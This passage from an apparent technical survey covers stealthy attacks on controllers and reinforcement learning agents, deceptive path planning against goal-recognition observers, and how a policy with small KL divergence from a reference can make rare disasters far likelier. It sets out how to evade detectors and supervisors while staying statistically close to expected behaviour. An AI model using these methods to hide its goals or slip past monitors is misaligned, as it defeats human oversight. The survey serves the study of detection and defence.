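The attacker in Bai and colleagues' model replaces the controller's commands before they reach the actuators. The controller's filter still uses the original commands, so it estimates the state badly. But the sensor readings are genuine, so any error in predicting them shows up in the innovations. The attacker has to keep this error small to keep the innovations close to their usual distribution.

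Bai and colleagues measure the damage by the long-run average of the squared estimation error, as it appears in the predicted readings. They scale each component by the normal variance of the innovations. If the system has m sensor outputs, an ε-stealthy attack can add at most m · (d − 1) to this error, where d is the larger solution of

d = 1 + 2ε/m + log d

The worst attack multiplies the variance of the innovations by d. For a single output, the table gives d and the minimum average number of steps that a detector with full knowledge of the attack needs to gather 100-to-1 evidence.

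| Divergence rate ε (nats per step) | Variance factor d | Steps for 100-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | never |
| 0.001 | 1.06 | 4,605 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 461 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 46 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 5 |

When the divergence rate ε is small, the added error is roughly 2√ε, so an attacker who settles for doing a tenth of the damage can reduce ε a hundredfold. For large ε, the added error grows almost linearly, by about 2 units per nat. At ε = 0 the added error is zero, so a strictly stealthy attacker does no damage by this measure.

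An attacker can reach the bound if the actuators can produce any desired pattern of readings, a property engineers call right-invertibility. Knowing the current state gives the attacker no further advantage. For systems that are not right-invertible, the best attack Bai and colleagues found fell somewhat short of the bound. Their analysis excludes systems with invariant zeros, where some commands can move the plant without affecting the readings.

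### Why false sensor readings can do unlimited damage

If the attacker falsifies the sensor readings, the innovations no longer reflect the real error. Khazraei and Pajic prove that the attacker can then drive some systems arbitrarily far from their intended state, however small ε is. Two conditions together are sufficient:

- With feedback, the system is incrementally exponentially stable. Two runs that start in different states but experience the same noise converge exponentially fast.
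- Without feedback, the plant is incrementally unstable. For every run there is another that starts arbitrarily close to it, receives the same commands and noise, and eventually ends up as far away as one likes.

Many machines meet both conditions, because stabilizing an unstable plant is a common reason to have a controller. Some aircraft, for example, are deliberately unstable so that they respond more readily.

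Feedback hides the attack because the controller responds to the false readings as it would to real ones. These readings describe a plausible run of the same plant from a slightly different starting point, and the controller's corrections soon make that imaginary run converge to the run that would have happened without an attack. The divergence added at each step shrinks exponentially, so the total stays finite however long the attack lasts.

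The attack does damage because the real plant is unstable. It receives commands that suit the imaginary one, so nothing corrects the small gap between the two, and the gap grows.

Suppose the gap grows by 10% per step. A gap of 0.001 then reaches 1 after 73 steps, and one that starts ten times smaller needs only 24 more. Khazraei and Pajic's bound on the total divergence is proportional to the square of the initial gap, so making that gap ten times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of a hundred. Starting with a smaller gap therefore makes the attack stealthier and delays the damage without reducing it.

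For linear systems, the conditions are that the plant is unstable on its own and stable under feedback. If the plant were stable on its own, the gap would shrink to zero.

Khazraei and Pajic simulated an attack on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller balances upright. The rod tilted beyond its safe range of 60 degrees to either side and fell, while the innovations looked the same as before. The theorem covers every detector, but the simulation used only the common chi-squared detector, which checks whether the innovations are larger than usual.

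In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) extend the analysis to controllers that rely on camera images or similar data. They find that a system is more vulnerable when the uncontrolled plant diverges faster and when the controlled system converges faster. Better control can make a stealthy attack easier because it removes the attack's traces more quickly.

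### Attacks on an agent's actions

*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies the trade-off between an attack's damage and its detectability in Markov decision processes. The adversary intercepts the victim's actions and substitutes others. The victim sees each state and knows which action it chose, but not which action took effect. It calculates its reward from the chosen action, so the reward does not reveal the substitution.

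Earlier researchers had tried to hide such attacks by limiting the size of each change. Russo and Proutiere object that a small change can still be easy to detect, because its visibility depends on how the environment responds. They treat detection as the problem of noticing quickly that a process has changed at some unknown time. If the victim accepts one false alarm every T steps on average, then for large T its worst-case average delay in detecting the attack is at least about

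log(T) / I

Here I is the information rate, the average divergence per step between the next-state distribution under the attack and the one the victim's own action would have produced. CUSUM, a standard detector, achieves this delay when T is large. It adds up log-likelihood ratios and resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. With one false alarm per million steps, the delay is about 138 steps at an information rate of 0.1 nats and 1,380 steps at 0.01.

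Russo and Proutiere also look for the least detectable attack that lowers the victim's average reward to a given level. Minimizing the information rate directly is difficult, so they use linear programming to minimize an upper bound on it. An operator can use the result to compare how detectable an attack would be under different policies.

They tested the approach on a simulated inventory, where the victim manages stock under uncertain demand. An attack optimized for low detectability took about three times as long to detect as one that only limited the size of its changes, although both reduced the reward by similar amounts. The less detectable attack chose its actions at random. They also prove that randomness helps in linear systems, where the best Gaussian random attack balances damage and detectability better than the best deterministic one.

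In the linear model, stealth limits the damage an attacker can do. As the attacker gives more weight to damage, the controlled system approaches instability and the information rate rises. An attack that makes the system unstable is not stealthy, because the victim in this model observes the true state.

### Illusory attacks on an agent's observations

An adversary who controls what the victim observes can do more. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies such attacks on reinforcement learning agents. It defines an ε-illusory attack as one that lowers the victim's reward as far as possible while keeping the divergence between the normal and attacked distributions of the victim's whole trajectory at or below ε.

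A one-step example shows that an attack with zero divergence can still be harmful. The environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the victim has to choose the right action for the state it observes. If the adversary always reports the wrong state, the expected reward falls from 1 to 0, but the victim can detect the attack because the two observations swap frequencies. If the adversary misreports the state in only two thirds of runs, it can leave both frequencies unchanged and still reduce the expected reward to 1/6. This strictly stealthy attack does most of the possible damage, whereas a strictly stealthy attack on the actuators in Bai and colleagues' model does none.

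The example works only if the victim does not see its reward while it operates. Otherwise, its unusually frequent failures would reveal the attack.

Franzmeyer and colleagues put the normal distribution first in the KL divergence, while the other definitions put it second. They take this order from research on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking data. With this order, the divergence can be small even if the attack sometimes reveals itself by producing an observation that never occurs in normal operation. But Pinsker's inequality holds in both orders, so such observations must be rare when the divergence is small.

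The experiments used four standard simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that making the victim more robust helps mainly against small changes to its observations. One method, randomized smoothing, improved the victim's performance under attack by 61% on average when the changes were small, but by only 15% when they could be four times as large. The victim has to rely more on detection against larger changes.

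They then gave the victim an anomaly detector trained on normal trajectories and set it to a false-alarm rate of 3%. It caught two older kinds of attack almost every time and illusory attacks only rarely. The older attacks did more damage if the victim ignored the detector. When the researchers counted every detected attack as harmless, illusory attacks did the most damage on average. But they had tuned ε to this detector's sensitivity in each task, so a different detector might catch more illusory attacks.

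People had similar difficulty detecting illusory attacks. Ten participants watched a video of each of two systems in normal operation and then judged whether further videos showed the same system. They recognized the older attacks with high accuracy but were almost as likely to accept a video of an illusory attack as one of normal operation, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten participants and short videos, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

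### Are attacks on the state harder to detect than attacks on the sensors?

*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) compares the two types of attack in one model. The attacker can disturb the plant's motion (a state attack), bias the sensor readings (an observation attack), or do both. The controller receives only noisy readings and uses a Kalman filter that assumes there is no attack.

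Zhou and Hu measure detectability by the KL divergence, over the whole period, between the innovations under attack and those in normal operation. They calculate it by squaring the shift that the attack causes in the average innovation, scaling it by the sensor noise, summing the result over time and halving the expected total.

They find that state attacks are inherently harder to detect than observation attacks when the attacker fixes the attack in advance and the system's dynamics do not change over time. An observation attack on its own always disturbs the innovations, so a detector can in principle find it, but a state attack on its own may leave them undisturbed. According to Zhou and Hu's formula, however, a state attack is invisible only if its accumulated effect never reaches the sensor readings. If the sensors measure the whole state, every state attack leaves a trace.

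The finding is compatible with the unlimited damage that Khazraei and Pajic's sensor attacks can do, because Zhou and Hu count an attack as detectable if it disturbs the innovations at all. Khazraei and Pajic's attacks disturb them, but so little in total that no detector gains an advantage of more than ε.

Zhou and Hu also identify a weakness of the chi-squared detector. As the time between readings shrinks, it responds only to the size of the random fluctuations in the innovations. The attacks in their model shift the average of the innovations and leave the fluctuations unchanged, so the detector misses them, whereas the likelihood ratio accounts for the shift.

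Knowing about past attacks may not be enough to stop new ones. In one simulation, Zhou and Hu let the controller learn every detail of each attack and adjust to it before the next round. This partly restored its performance, but the attacker redesigned the attack each time, and the attacks kept getting larger and doing more damage.

### What the attacker must know and control

All these models give the attacker a great deal of information.

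| Work | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Commands to the actuators | The linear model, the noise statistics and the original commands |
| Khazraei and Pajic, first model | All sensor readings | The plant's equations, its exact state and the commands |
| Khazraei and Pajic, second model | All sensor readings | The equations of the plant and the controller, and an estimate of the state |
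| Russo and Proutiere | The victim's actions | The state, the chosen action and the reward function; the attacker can learn the rest |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | The victim's observations | The environment's transition probabilities, the true state and the victim's past observations and actions; the attacker can also test the victim's policy |
| Zhou and Hu | The plant's motion and the sensor readings | The linear model and the controller's objective, but only the corrupted readings |

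Khazraei and Pajic's second model does not assume that the attacker knows the plant's exact state. Under somewhat stronger stability conditions, an attacker whose estimate has a bounded error can still drive the plant arbitrarily far, but ε then depends on the size of the error. Their bound on the total divergence also gains a term that grows with every step, so it guarantees little for a long attack. Noise hides the attack, but it also makes the attacker's estimate worse if the attacker relies on the plant's own sensors.

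In linear systems the attacker needs much less information. They only have to know the equations for how the state evolves and how the sensors measure it, not the current state, the commands or the design of the controller. Keeping the controller secret therefore does little to prevent the attack.

Protecting sensors is more promising. Khazraei and Pajic's main theorems assume that the attacker controls all of them, but in a linear system the attacker needs only the sensors that register any one of the plant's unstable motions. An operator can therefore block this kind of attack by securing, for each unstable motion, at least one sensor that registers it.

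## How does plan recognition measure deception?

The supervisors and controllers described so far know what normal behavior looks like and check for departures from it. In plan recognition, the observer has a list of the agent's possible destinations but no reference policy. The observer tries to work out which destination the agent has chosen before the agent gets there.

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, describe a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five destinations. An observer plans to send an assassin to the right place as soon as the destination is clear. The convoy's safety depends on the goal posterior, the probability the observer gives to each possible goal after seeing part of the trajectory. Researchers in this field measure deception by how wrong that posterior is, and for how long.

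### Inferring a goal from part of a path

Older plan-recognition systems compared an agent's actions with a library of stored plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds the cheapest way to reach a given goal. They assume that an agent is more likely to follow a cheap plan than an expensive one. For each possible goal G and observed sequence of actions O, the planner computes the cost of the cheapest plan that includes those actions and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The cost difference is

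Δ(G, O) = cost(G, with O) − cost(G, without O)

A small or negative difference means that the observed actions are a sensible way to reach G. The observer turns it into a likelihood with

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β · Δ(G, O))

and then applies Bayes' rule to get the goal posterior. The constant β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to avoid unnecessary cost. In a 2009 version of the method, Ramírez and Geffner had kept only those goals for which the observed actions fitted an optimal plan, so one wasted step could rule out the right goal.

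An honest agent does not always reveal its goal quickly. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's tests, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer saw a tenth of the actions, an average of six words tied for most likely, and the true word was always among them. The average number of tied words fell to 2.2 when the observer saw half the actions and to 1.1 when it saw all of them.

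For movement on a map, the calculation becomes much simpler. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, prove that an observer can rank the goals from the agent's starting point and current location alone, using

cost difference = cost(current location → G) − cost(start → G)

The route between the agent's starting point and its current location doesn't affect the ranking of goals, because the agent has already travelled it, whatever its goal. An airport surveillance system could therefore use a passenger's entrance and a single sighting to rank the gates the passenger might be heading for. It could even compute the probability of each goal for every location in advance.

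*Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) converts these differences into probabilities by making the probability of each goal proportional to exp(−cost difference). This treats all goals as equally likely at the start.

### Deceptive steps and the last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina take the terms dissimulation (hiding what is real) and simulation (showing what is false) from the military theory of deception. On a map, the only thing an agent can hide or fake is its destination.

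A step is truthful if the observer gives the true goal a higher probability than any other goal, and deceptive otherwise. Every deceptive step dissimulates, because the observer cannot single out the true goal. A deceptive step also simulates if some false goal is more probable than the true one. Masters and Sardina measure the strength of simulation by the difference in probability between the most probable false goal and the true goal. They measure the strength of dissimulation by the Shannon entropy of the observer's posterior over goals, which is highest when all goals are equally likely.

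Every path to the goal stops being deceptive eventually, because the observer sees the agent arrive and stay. The last deceptive point is the last deceptive step on the path, after which every step is truthful. Two measures describe the path as a whole:

- Deceptive density is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps.
- Deceptive extent is the progress the agent has made at the last deceptive point. It equals the cost of the cheapest path from the start to the goal, minus the cost of the cheapest path from the last deceptive point to the goal.

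By design, extent does not depend on the length of the path the agent takes. An agent that circles a false goal a hundred times deceives the observer for longer but gets no closer to its own goal, so its extent does not increase.

### Two goals on a grid

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) on an open grid and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Each step adds 1 to the length of its path. Its true goal is at (4, 4), and a decoy is at (−4, 4). Both are eight steps away, and the observer at first considers them equally likely.

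The agent goes up four times and then right four times. Each step up brings it one step closer to both goals, so the goal posterior stays at 50/50. At (0, 4), halfway along its path, the agent has revealed nothing about its goal. The path is also one of the shortest, so hiding the goal adds no steps.

The first step right takes it to (1, 4), three steps from the true goal and five from the decoy. The cost differences are 3 − 8 = −5 and 5 − 8 = −3, so the odds are e² to 1, and the probability of the true goal rises to 0.88. After the second step right it is 0.98. The last deceptive point is therefore (0, 4), where the two goals are equally probable. The extent is 8 − 4 = 4, and with four truthful steps the density is 1/4.

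Suppose a supervisor had told the agent to go right four times and then up four times. The agent's first step up has probability zero under this reference policy, so the trajectory divergence is infinite. An observer learns nothing about the agent's goal from the first half of the path, but can detect the deviation from the supervisor's instructions immediately.

A loyal agent, by contrast, goes right first, so its divergence is zero, but the observer gives its true goal a probability of 0.88 after one step.

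The figure of 0.88 depends on the observer. Ramírez and Geffner's original likelihood with β = 1 gives 0.81 for the same step. An observer who weights costs a tenth as much would get only 0.55 with the simpler formula. Extent and density are the same in all these cases because they depend only on which goal is most likely. But unequal starting probabilities can change them. If the observer initially gives the decoy a probability of 0.9, the first step right raises the true goal's probability only to 0.45, and the deception lasts one step longer.

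### How far an agent can get before it reveals its goal

No path can be deceptive all the way. Masters and Sardina calculate a radius around the true goal within which every step is truthful, however the agent got there. For a start s, a true goal g and a false goal f, the radius is

[cost(g → f) + cost(s → g) − cost(s → f)] / 2

If there are several false goals, the radius is the smallest of the results. On a coarse map, the actual radius can be slightly larger because there may be no location exactly at that distance. In the example, the radius is (8 + 8 − 8)/2 = 4, so no path has a greater extent than "up, then right". With a second decoy at (2, 4), on the way to the true goal, the radius would be (2 + 8 − 6)/2 = 2. The agent could then hide its goal until it had passed that decoy.

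The most obvious way to deceive the observer is to walk to a false goal first and then turn to the real one. In the example with one decoy, this doubles the path cost from 8 to 16. For a while, the observer assigns the wrong goal a probability close to 1, but the last deceptive point is still (0, 4), and density and extent are unchanged. A human would probably realize something was wrong as soon as the agent left the decoy, but Masters and Sardina's observer would not, because it uses only the starting point and the current location.

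They compared this detour with three strategies that take shorter paths, using 50 problems from video game maps, each with three false goals. All four head for a point on the edge of the radius. One takes the shortest path there, another favors routes closer to the false goal, and a third avoids every location where the true goal would be the most likely one. The table shows how often the paths were deceptive at different points before the radius.

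| Strategy | Average path cost | Deceptive at 10% of the way | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the true goal | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% |
| Via the false goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest path via the edge of the radius | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% |
| The same, favoring the false goal | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 68% |
| Avoiding all truthful locations | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

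Avoiding truthful locations made the path only 15% longer than the shortest path, while the detour via the false goal made it 74% longer. The first row shows that an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone still often takes deceptive steps, because its shortest path also leads toward other goals.

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira et al., 2023) extends deceptive planning from paths to planning problems in general and proposes new measures for them.

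### Observers who expect some inefficiency

Masters and Sardina assume that the agent's moves always succeed. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, study agents in random environments and use an observer based on the principle of maximum entropy. This observer expects the agent to keep its costs low but otherwise to behave as randomly as possible. If moves always succeed, the observer expects each complete route to a goal with probability proportional to

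exp(−cost/α)

The parameter α is the amount of inefficiency the observer expects. When α is near zero, the observer expects only the most efficient routes, and in the two-goal example a single step to the right would identify the goal. As α grows, the observer expects the agent to wander, and every partial path becomes equally compatible with every goal.

The agent can deceive by exaggerating or by being ambiguous. To exaggerate, it minimizes the true goal's probability minus that of the most likely false goal. To be ambiguous, it minimizes the differences between the probabilities of all goals. These probabilities again depend only on the start and the current state, so each state has a fixed deception cost. The total cost is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, and the agent can find its best policy by linear programming. Karabag and colleagues' supervisory-control problem uses the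 same variables, but its KL objective is convex rather than linear.

On a small grid where each step cost 10, the best exaggerated path depended strongly on α. With α at 1 or below, the agent only had to avoid the squares that an efficient traveler to its goal would use. With α around 5 or 6, it had to move closer to the decoy to be convincing. With α at 20 or above, it took the shortest path to its true goal, because the observer found any route plausible and no particular route could mislead it.

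Deception also takes time. On a map of Manhattan with realistic travel times, an agent that had to arrive within 40 minutes with probability 0.8 first drove toward the decoy. With a limit of 30 minutes, it drove straight to its goal.

### Deceptive reinforcement learning

An agent may also have a goal more general than reaching a destination. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that tries to hide its reward function, the rule that sets how much reward it gets for each outcome. The observer knows a set of possible reward functions but not which one is real.

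The agent first learns a Q-function for each reward function, which estimates the future reward from taking an action in a given state. At each step, the observer compares the value of the chosen action with that of the best available action. The observer adds up the shortfalls over the trajectory and assigns lower probability to reward functions with larger totals. If reward is the negative of travel cost, this gives the same answer as the cost-difference formula. In the two-goal example, stepping right is optimal for the true goal and falls 2 short of the best action for the decoy, so the true goal's probability is again 0.88.

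Liu and colleagues test two ways to deceive this observer. In the ambiguity model, the agent considers only actions that bring it closer to its real reward and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It ignores false reward functions that its behavior has already made implausible, since trying to keep them all plausible can make it zigzag. In the irrationality model, the agent gives some weight to actions that make little sense under any of the reward functions.

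They measured the average strength of simulation along each path in route planning and in the game Pacman. A positive value means the observer favored a false reward function. An honest agent scored −0.24, an ambiguous one −0.16, and two irrational ones −0.13 and −0.009. The true reward function was significantly harder to infer from all three deceptive agents than from the honest one. But none had a positive average, so they mostly weakened the observer's belief in the true function without making the observer favor a false one. The more irrational agent sometimes needed more than four times as many steps as the honest one.

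### Tests with human observers

These measures assume an observer who calculates costs correctly and does not expect to be deceived. Many people miscalculate costs or expect to be deceived, so several groups have tested deceptive paths on human participants.

Savas and colleagues showed 320 people the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of an agent's path across a 9×9 grid with two possible goals, and asked them to guess where the agent was going. Each person saw only one path. The path from Savas and colleagues' method led to wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path, and twice as often as a path from an older method that improves its route in small steps. A detour via the decoy, the goal the agent wasn't heading for, also worked well. Both the detour and the path from Savas and colleagues' method misled people up to about the halfway point.

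In a second study, 240 people saw paths on a map with four possible goals. The detour went through the false goal closest to the true one. That false goal happened to lie on the shortest path, so the detour concealed little, and Savas and colleagues' method did significantly better. Their method did not beat the older method on people's first guesses, but it was significantly better at keeping the true goal out of people's first two guesses.

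Liu and colleagues told their 69 participants that the agent might be trying to deceive them. Each participant estimated the probability of each destination for 38 partial paths. After a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. They were less accurate than the algorithm even when the agent was honest, and early on they tended to consider a false destination more likely than the true one. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants suspected the honest agent of a feint because they expected deception. The warning therefore seems to have made the honest agent's destination harder to identify, although the study had no unwarned group for comparison.

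Masters and colleagues asked 30 people to watch videos of robots and vehicles in a warehouse, a hospital and a delivery network. Some possible goals were dangerous, such as a robot touching an MRI machine. Participants could press one button when they became suspicious and another to stop the agent. One type of agent made repeated detours toward arbitrary places, another moved so that a safe goal stayed as likely as a dangerous one, and a third loitered near a dangerous goal. The rest went directly to a safe or a dangerous goal.

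| Behavior | Share of trials marked suspicious | Average steps before marking | Average distance to nearest dangerous goal at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Repeated detours | 88% | 30.2 | 11.6 |
| Ambiguous between goals | 85% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 14.6 |

Deception delayed suspicion but rarely prevented it. Agents that made detours or stayed ambiguous got about three steps closer to a dangerous goal before participants noticed them. Detection rates may have been high partly because four of the five behaviors led toward a dangerous goal and participants knew that some agents might be malicious.

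People react to more than an agent's probable destination. Participants watched the loitering agents for an average of 8.2 actions between becoming suspicious and stopping them, compared with 2.5 for agents that went directly to a dangerous goal. Masters and colleagues define suspicious behavior as a departure from what is normal or expected, where the motive is unknown and there is some risk, which brings expected behavior back into plan recognition.

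### Observers who learn

An observer who sees the same agent many times can learn its habits. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* with a neural network first trained on honest paths. In each of 400 rounds, the network received the first 40% to 60% of an agent's path and predicted which of five goals the agent was heading for. It then received the rest of the path and the true goal.

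Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model deceived the network well at first, but its effect steadily declined because it kept producing much the same path, and the network learned to associate the beginning of that path with the goal. An agent that adjusted its policy after every round also became less deceptive, because each adjustment responded to a version of the network that had since improved. Agents that anticipated the network's learning stayed deceptive for longer. But in a variant where pirates chased the agent to its predicted goal, every type of agent was easier to catch after more rounds.

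The two-goal example shows why a fixed strategy fails. Suppose the observer learns that agents bound for the true goal always go up first, while agents bound for the decoy choose at random among its 70 shortest paths. Half of those 70 paths begin with a step up, so the first step up raises the probability of the true goal from 0.5 to 0.67. Only one begins with four steps up, so after four steps, halfway along the path, the probability is 0.986. A naive observer learned nothing from the same path. To hide its goal from an observer who knows its habits, the agent has to move as it would if it had the other goal.

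### Observers who intervene

Some observers can act on what they believe. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) lets the observer place an obstacle in the agent's way. The observer picks the location that would most increase the agent's expected travel cost under the current posterior over goals.

Deception then matters only if it changes where the observer puts the obstacle or how much harm the observer expects to do. Suppose the observer in the two-goal example can block the way to either goal, which adds ten steps for an agent heading there and none for any other agent. When both goals are equally likely, the observer expects to add five steps whichever way it blocks. Once the true goal has a probability of 0.88, the observer blocks the way there and expects to add 8.8 steps.

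Suttle and colleagues derive two measures of deception from this. The first is the cost that the observer expects its best intervention to add for the agent. An agent that minimizes this measure behaves ambiguously. The second is the cost that the same intervention would actually add, given the agent's true goal. An agent that minimizes it exaggerates its interest in a false goal so that the observer places the obstacle where it does no harm.

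They compared these measures with Savas and colleagues' on two grids. The older methods sometimes made the agent take long detours to create uncertainty about goals the observer could not block access to. The new measures worked best while the agent's movements strongly affected the observer's beliefs and an obstacle could still do a lot of damage, which was during steps 1 to 5 on the first grid and steps 19 to 30 on the second. The older methods did better on the first grid after that period, and the older ambiguity method did better on the second grid after step 26, before the period ended.

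### Expected behavior and inferred goals compared

The table compares three paths in the two-goal example using both kinds of measure, the distance from an expected policy and the error in an observer's belief about the goal.

| Path to the true goal | Cost | Divergence if the supervisor expects "right, then up" | Divergence if the supervisor expects "up, then right" | Deceptive extent | Deceptive density |
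|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then up | 8 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1/8 |
| Up, then right | 8 | infinite | 0 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Via the decoy | 16 | infinite | infinite | 4 | 1/4 |

A different reference policy completely changes the divergence of the first two paths but does not affect their extent or density. For a given path, those two measures depend only on the map, the list of goals and the observer's assumptions about the agent.

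Both approaches still rely on likelihood ratios. The supervisor's ratio compares the reference policy with some other policy, and the observer's compares policies for two different goals. Goal recognition can also use KL divergence directly. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado et al., 2022), the observer learns a policy for each possible goal, and one of the paper's methods selects the goal whose policy has the smallest KL divergence from the observed behavior.

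The two approaches also fail in different circumstances. If the observer's list of goals omits the true one, the observer will always settle on a wrong goal, but a supervisor can still notice a deviation without knowing its purpose. The divergence is zero when the reference policy already serves the agent's goal, though an observer who knows of that goal may recognize it within a few steps.

Evidence of a fixed deviation builds up over repeated runs. On a fully visible path, however, the agent only needs to hide its goal until it arrives, and it may only want to delay recognition by a few steps.

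## How far can outcomes move when behavior barely changes?

If an agent's trajectory divergence is small, a supervisor will find it hard to tell the agent from a loyal one, even though its average results can be far worse. The probabilities of common outcomes cannot change much at a small divergence, but a rare outcome can become thousands of times more likely. If that outcome is bad enough, it can greatly worsen the average.

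### The minimum cost of making an event likelier

Suppose an event, such as reaching a forbidden state, has probability q under the reference policy and probability p under the agent's policy. Sort all trajectories into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't. The trajectory divergence is then the sum of three terms:

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))
\+ p · (divergence between the two policies among trajectories with the event)
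\+ (1 − p) · (divergence between them among trajectories without it)

The terms on the second and third lines cannot be negative, so the first line is the least divergence a policy needs to raise the probability from q to p. This bound is the data-processing inequality for a supervisor who records only whether the event happened.

An agent reaches the minimum if it changes only how often the event happens, as the mixed policy in the four-state example does.

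| Example | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the agent's policy | Minimum KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state process | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.044 |
| San Francisco patrol | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 20×20 grid, looser reference policy (2019) | 0.007 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 20×20 grid, strict reference policy (2019) | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 2.51 |
| Rare disaster | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.082 |

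On the grid, the best policies that Karabag and colleagues found had divergences of 0.899 and 2.975 nats. The first is 2% above its minimum, which could come from rounding in the published probabilities. The second is 18% above its minimum. Under the strict reference policy, a loyal agent reaches the red state only through a series of unlucky slips. The deviating agent has to steer toward it, which produces different trajectories and probably explains the extra divergence.

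In the last row, a disaster becomes ten thousand times likelier for less than a tenth of a nat. When p is small and q is much smaller still, the minimum is approximately

p · (log(p/q) − 1)

The divergence is therefore roughly proportional to how often the agent causes the event, but it grows only with the logarithm of how rare the event was under the reference policy. If the disaster had a probability of one in a billion under that policy, raising it to 1% would produce a divergence of 0.151 nats, less than twice that of the previous example.

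An agent limited to a divergence of 0.01 nats can also raise the disaster's probability from one in a million to at most 0.16%. The maximum is 1.2% at 0.1 nats and 9.5% at 1 nat.

If the agent reaches the minimum, almost all the evidence against it comes from the disaster. Each run without a disaster counts 0.01 nats in the agent's favor. The first disaster adds 9.2 nats against it, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 to 1. A supervisor who knows exactly what to look for will usually detect this agent after about a hundred runs, but only because the harm has happened.

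### What a small divergence guarantees

Suppose every trajectory has a payoff for the supervisor, and the best and worst possible payoffs differ by R. The agent can change the average payoff only by shifting probability from some trajectories to others. The total amount it shifts is the total variation distance, and each unit of probability changes the average by at most R. With Pinsker's inequality, this gives

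change in average payoff ≤ R · TV ≤ R · √(KL/2)

The guarantee is useful for ordinary stakes. If a delivery robot earns between $0 and $10 per run, a divergence of 0.082 nats can change its average earnings by at most $2.03, and a divergence of 0.001 nats by at most 22 cents.

Suppose the robot could also start a fire that costs $10 million. R is then about $10 million, and at 0.082 nats the guarantee only limits the increase in average loss to about $2 million per run. The rare-disaster agent from the table stays well within this limit, but it raises the probability of a fire from one in a million to 1%, and the expected fire damage from $10 to $100,000 per run.

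To guarantee with this formula that expected damage rises by at most $10 per run, the supervisor would have to keep the divergence below 2 × 10⁻¹² nats. This limit is stricter than necessary because Pinsker's inequality ignores how rare the fire is. Doubling the fire's probability adds $10 to the expected damage and, by the two-outcome bound, requires a divergence of at least 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ nats. Even with a deviation of that size, a supervisor would need about 12 million runs on average to gather 100-to-1 evidence of it.

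*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies a related weakness in much of the theory on AI systems with imperfect objectives: existing results typically do not distinguish suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. The paper proposes measuring performance against two reference values. The baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a trajectory unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which the world takes on arbitrary configurations. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the baseline, but the outcome is catastrophic only if performance falls a large part of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value.

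Marklund and colleagues reject the worst possible outcome as a reference value because it is what a malicious agent would achieve, and they are concerned with an agent that does damage as a side effect. R, however, extends down to that worst outcome, so the limit R · √(KL/2) can exceed the gap between the baseline and orthogonal values even when the divergence is small. In that case, the limit does not rule out any catastrophe.

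### Payoffs with heavy tails

If payoffs have no upper or lower limit, R is infinite and the guarantee disappears. How far outcomes can move then depends on how quickly extreme payoffs become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers start with a base policy, a language model that can already write text. They train a reward model to predict which texts people prefer, then train the language model to earn a high reward. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base policy.

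A payoff is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function e^(−sx) with s > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the payoff is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, then for any target and any ε > 0, some payoff distribution has a mean above the target and a KL divergence from the base distribution below ε.

Suppose that under the base policy the payoff exceeds t with probability t⁻² for every t ≥ 1, so the average payoff is 2. The agent picks one large t and raises the probability of exceeding it from t⁻² to t⁻¹ᐟ². It doesn't change the relative probabilities among payoffs above t or among payoffs below t.

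| t | Base probability of exceeding t | Agent's probability of exceeding t | Agent's average payoff | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 22 | 0.596 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 202 | 0.128 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 2,002 | 0.020 |
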